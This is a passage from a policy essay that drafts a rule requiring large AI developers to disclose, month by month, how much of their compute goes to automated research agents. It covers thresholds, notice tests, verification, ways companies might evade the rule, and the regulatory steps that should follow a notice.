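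Public reporting lets independent researchers examine the figures even if the government has no interest in them, but rivals can read them too. A company that learns a competitor has moved a third of its chips to agents may hurry to do the same, so disclosure could speed up the race it was supposed to expose. Confidential reports avoid this, and companies may be more candid in them, but the public then has to trust officials to notice a problem and act on it.

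The proposals also differ on when a company should report. Delaney and colleagues would require a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This rule is easy to apply and would have covered Mythos Preview in February, but it would miss a company that went from 1,000 agents to 100,000 without changing the model. Their definition of internal use covers unreleased models, and released models only when staff can use them with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters, so ordinary copies of a released model might not count. They also think reports can generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk model, which makes sense for judging what one model might do but not for tracking how a company allocates its chips.

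Fist and colleagues, in their report for the Institute for Progress, propose thresholds under which a company would move people and compute out of dangerous research and into either serving customers and developing new applications, or research on safety and on society's defences. They also give five criteria for laws passed before anyone knows how serious the danger is. Such laws should target only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, be worthwhile even if the danger never materialises, avoid penalising cautious companies, and avoid creating an apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. A disclosure rule can probably meet these criteria more easily than a limit on research can.

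The UK is working on voluntary standards. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, aims to explain what evidence would help governments and the public track automated research. According to Inc. Russia, AISI planned to publish draft standards within weeks, including one on the transparency of automated research. In its letter to the prime minister, AISI acknowledged that many of the statistics behind its warning came from the companies' own assessments. A voluntary standard could still establish definitions that a legislature would otherwise have to write itself.

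### A draft rule

The numbers in the illustrative draft below are guesses that a regulator would have to revise after a year or so of real data.

| Clause | Draft |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any AI developer that, with its affiliates, uses at least 0.5% of the world's AI compute |
| Quantities | Total chip-hours, divided into customer use, research agents, experiments, final training runs, data generation, safety monitoring, other internal use, idle time and unclassified use; agents' total running time; number of research staff; the date when staff began using each new model |
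| Definitions | Each job belongs where its purpose puts it, whichever model it uses and whoever launched it |
| Frequency | Monthly, within 15 days of the end of the month |
| Prompt notice | Within five working days, if research agents use at least 5% of all compute and their share has doubled, or if agents and experiments together have gained at least 10 percentage points |
| Recipient | A technical institute, with a separate agency to enforce the rule |
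| Secrecy | Exact figures stay confidential; the institute publishes a broad band for each company six months later |
| Verification | Outside evaluators check random samples of jobs and compare the total with suppliers' bills |
| Penalties | Daily fines for late reports; fines based on revenue, and personal liability for an executive, for knowingly false ones |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply to those that also have revenue above $500 million. Legislators could use the same tests to decide which companies a disclosure rule covers, and companies already know how to apply them. But revenue is a poor test, because a company with little revenue can do a great deal of research. Safe Superintelligence, for example, was founded in 2024 with the plan of building a very advanced system before selling any product.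 Training size is also a poor test, because automated research could improve models that stay below the threshold.

A threshold based on how much compute a company uses fits the rule's purpose more closely, and it could be set at 0.5% of the world's total. By Epoch AI's estimates, that share was between 58,000 and 87,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, that much compute costs $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, so the rule would not apply to universities or most start-ups. A fixed number of chips would be simpler, but the world's capacity more than triples each year, so the rule would soon cover companies it was not meant to include. The regulator could publish the year's number each January so that companies would know whether the rule applied to them.

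**Quantities and definitions.** Companies should report chip-hours rather than spending, which is easier to report but can stay almost unchanged when chips are moved from one use to another. Chip-hours should be converted to H100 equivalents at rates the regulator sets, because a company that set its own rates could create or hide a surge by changing them. Companies should also report how long their agents run, as a check on efficiency. If agents run three times as long on the same chip-hours, they have probably become more efficient, and chip-hours alone would not show the extra work.

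The rule should define safety monitoring carefully, because a company could hide research agents in that category. It could limit the category to models that can only approve, block or report what another model does. An agent that repairs and restarts failed experiments can change code and launch jobs, so it would count as a research agent.

Companies should report jobs that fit no other category on a separate "unclassified" line, and explain that line when it exceeds, say, 5% of their compute. Counting all these jobs as research agents would often create false surges, and counting them as other internal use would give companies a place to hide compute. A company that changes how it classifies jobs should report under both the old and new methods for three months, so that nobody mistakes the change for a surge.

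**Frequency.** Monthly reports cost more than quarterly ones because the company has to recheck its classifier by hand each time. Checking a sample of 1,000 chip-hours every month would take roughly one full-time employee. But quarterly reporting would be too slow for a quantity that can double every month, since it could grow eightfold between reports. A live feed would be faster, but it would give officials mostly noise, and anyone who broke into it could see the company's plans as they changed.

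**Prompt notice.** This part of the rule has two tests because automation could raise either the agents' share or, as in Dean's forecast, the share that goes to experiments. Each test compares the current share with the one in the company's last notice, or with the share a year earlier if the company has not given notice since then. The table applies both tests to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Agents' share of all compute | Agents and experiments together | Does the company give notice? |
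|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company A, which puts its new internal inference into agents | 5% to 15% | 40% to 45% | Yes, because the agents' share tripled |
| Invented company B, which puts most of it into safety monitoring | 5% to 5% | 40% to 35% | No |
| Dean's forecast, 2026 to early 2027 | 4% to 6% | 10% to 20% | Yes, because the combined share rose 10 points |
| Dean's forecast, early to late 2027 | 6% to 6% | 20% to 41% | Yes, because the combined share rose 21 points |
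| Invented company with weak sales, which gives spare chips to agents | 5% to 25% | 40% to 55% | Yes, on both tests, though the agents are no better |

Test (a) alone, the doubling of the agents' share, would have missed both of Dean's surges. Neither test catches a company whose research budget stays fixed while its agents need fewer chips as they improve, though the monthly figures on running time might.

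The 5% floor prevents a series of notices in the first months of adoption, when a rise in agents' share from 0.1% to 0.2% means very little. If the share then rises steadily, this test would produce at most five notices, at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. A lower floor would give earlier warning but more false alarms.

In the United States, the natural recipient for these reports is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a technical office in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Progress recommends giving it at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly. CAISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models and might lose some of that goodwill if it could fine them, so another agency should handle penalties. A state office could receive the reports sooner, since California and New York already have laws to amend, but a company would then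 face several sets of definitions.

To protect company secrets, the published bands could be under 5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–40% and over 40%, so that each step up is roughly a doubling. The public would learn that a company's agents had gone from under 5% to 10–20%, which is more than OpenAI's figures show, while rivals would not learn the size of any project. A six-month delay makes the information less useful to competitors, but it also makes the bands useless as an early warning for the public, which is a real drawback of the draft. A government that did not trust its own officials to act might prefer to publish within weeks.

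**Verification.** Embedded evaluators could do most of the verification, and companies are beginning to let them in. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of them. Larsen and Dean say such evaluators would need a database with a row for every workload, listing its type, user, kind of chip, chip-hours, model and data. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's whole compute, auditors could confirm that the agents' share had gone from 20% to 40%, but not that it had gone from 5% to 10%, so the first notices would rest mainly on the company's own word.

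SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which at $2 per chip-hour would pay for about 17 minutes of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million. The draft rule uses the EU's limits for deliberate lies. For late reports, a fine worth 1% of the company's daily compute would cost a company with a million chips about $480,000 a day. Honest errors that a company corrects itself should carry no fine, because otherwise staff will have a reason to keep quiet about them.

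### Ways around the rule

Companies could relabel their agents' compute as another category of use. Customer use is the most tempting category because it is the largest and evaluators may not be allowed to read what customers do. Some customers pay for the company to keep no record of their requests, and Larsen and Dean devote an appendix to classifying this compute. A company could run its own agents through an account that looks like one of these customers. Evaluators can catch this without reading the requests by checking that the customer exists, has no ties to the company and pays its bills.

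Random samples would probably expose other relabelling even if evaluators usually failed to recognise it. Suppose a company has disguised 3% of its chip-hours, and evaluators recognise a disguised chip-hour only one time in ten. A sample of 1,000 chip-hours would contain about three that they recognised, and the chance of finding none would be about 5%. One suspicious job would be weak evidence, but it would justify a larger sample.

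A company could also hire contractors to run the agents on chips the company doesn't rent. The draft's mention of affiliates doesn't cover contractors, so the rule should count any compute that a company pays for or directs, in any country. This would include an American company's data centres abroad and the compute used by a firm it pays to test its models. The rule should also count agents that the company rents from a rival, which would otherwise be counted only as the rival's customer use.

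A national disclosure rule is harder to apply to foreign companies. A country can make disclosure a condition of selling there, and Stuart Harvey of the data company Datactic told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the UK. This gives a country no leverage over a developer with no customers there. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that his principles include transparency and independent verification, and that he accepted that the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit that November. The Institute for Progress also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without another country's cooperation. Until one of these approaches works, a national rule will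 cover only the companies that country can reach, and they will complain, with some justification, that their foreign rivals report nothing.

The risk of leaks is a better reason to keep the report short than to require no report at all. Under the draft, each company would report about a dozen numbers a month. The raw logs, which contain the names of staff, models and datasets, would stay at the company, where evaluators could read them. A notice could still move a listed company's share price, so the law should bar officials who see the figures from trading in AI companies' shares, and treat leaks like those of other market-sensitive information.

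The cost of reporting looks small for companies of this size. If it took ten people who each cost the company $1 million a year, the total would be $10 million a year, or at most 1% of what the smallest covered company spends on compute. Requiring a label before each job can start would also delay research, by an amount that is harder to estimate. Automatic labels, with hand checks afterwards, would avoid most of this delay.

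Companies might also hold back useful automation to stay under a threshold. An agent that finds security flaws or tests a new model for dangerous behaviour uses the same kind of compute as one that makes the next model more capable. Managers who feared having to send a notice might cancel the security and testing work first, because it earns nothing. This would be a serious problem if a notice automatically brought limits, but a company loses little by sending one that brings only questions. Regulators could also look for companies that keep reporting figures just under the threshold, such as 4.8%, which would suggest that the threshold was affecting their behaviour. Companies could separately report how much of their agents' work was for safety, though they would have an incentive to overcount it.

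A company could also game the baseline by inflating it. It could run pointless agents for a month to raise agents' share of compute from 5% to 10%, give notice, and then not have to give notice again until the share reached 20%. For a company with a million chips, this would waste about $73 million of compute. Using a three-month average as the baseline would triple that cost. The combined test on agents and experiments would still apply.

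Larsen and Dean warn that their basic auditing method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. The same reasoning supports a disclosure rule with mild consequences. The more a company stands to lose by filing a notice, the better the verification has to be, and nobody has yet tried this kind of verification on a company that was resisting it.

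### What should follow a notice

The institute should first ask the company what else might explain the change, such as a new data centre, the end of a training run or a loss of customers. Such causes could easily account for most notices. The company should be able to answer from its records within a week. If the explanation holds up, the institute can close the matter and use the answer to set better thresholds.

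If it doesn't, evaluators should inspect the work itself. They could draw a fresh sample of agents' jobs, test the newest unreleased model and interview researchers about how their work had changed. They should also ask for the other measures that Chan and colleagues propose. A surge in agent compute would be concerning even without faster research if AI was also making more decisions and more errors were getting past human review. The company should meanwhile update its risk report, because an assessment written when agents used 5% of the chips may be wrong once they use 20%.

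This could all take about six weeks. If agent compute doubled every month, it would grow nearly threefold in that time. The rule could require the company to hold its agents at their current level until the inspection ends. This standstill would prevent further growth before inspectors finish, but it would also make every false alarm an expensive interruption and give companies a strong reason to avoid sending notices. It is probably better to let work continue as long as the company cooperates, and to impose a standstill if it refuses to answer or if evaluators find that it has disguised its agents.

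A permanent limit would need stronger evidence than a rise in compute. Anthropic's own threshold, two years of progress in one, is closer to what people fear, and a legislature could adopt something like it. But METR's measurement of the pace at Anthropic had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, so officials would have to make a judgement that a company could contest. The law should specify in advance who makes that judgement, what evidence they need and how the company can appeal.

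If officials did set a limit, it would have to apply to a kind of work across all of a company's models. When a restriction on one model freed up chips at OpenAI, researchers there quickly found other uses for most of them. In Larsen and Dean's example of a slowdown, research on capabilities falls to 20% of a company's compute and customers get 51%. The company would still earn money from its chips, so it could accept this limit more easily than an order to switch them off. Fist and colleagues point out that research under such limits might still improve AI much faster than it improves today.

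A limit should also have an end date. If it expired after 90 days unless officials renewed it and published their reasons, a mistaken decision would do less damage, and a government using the power against a company it disliked would have to justify the limit every three months.
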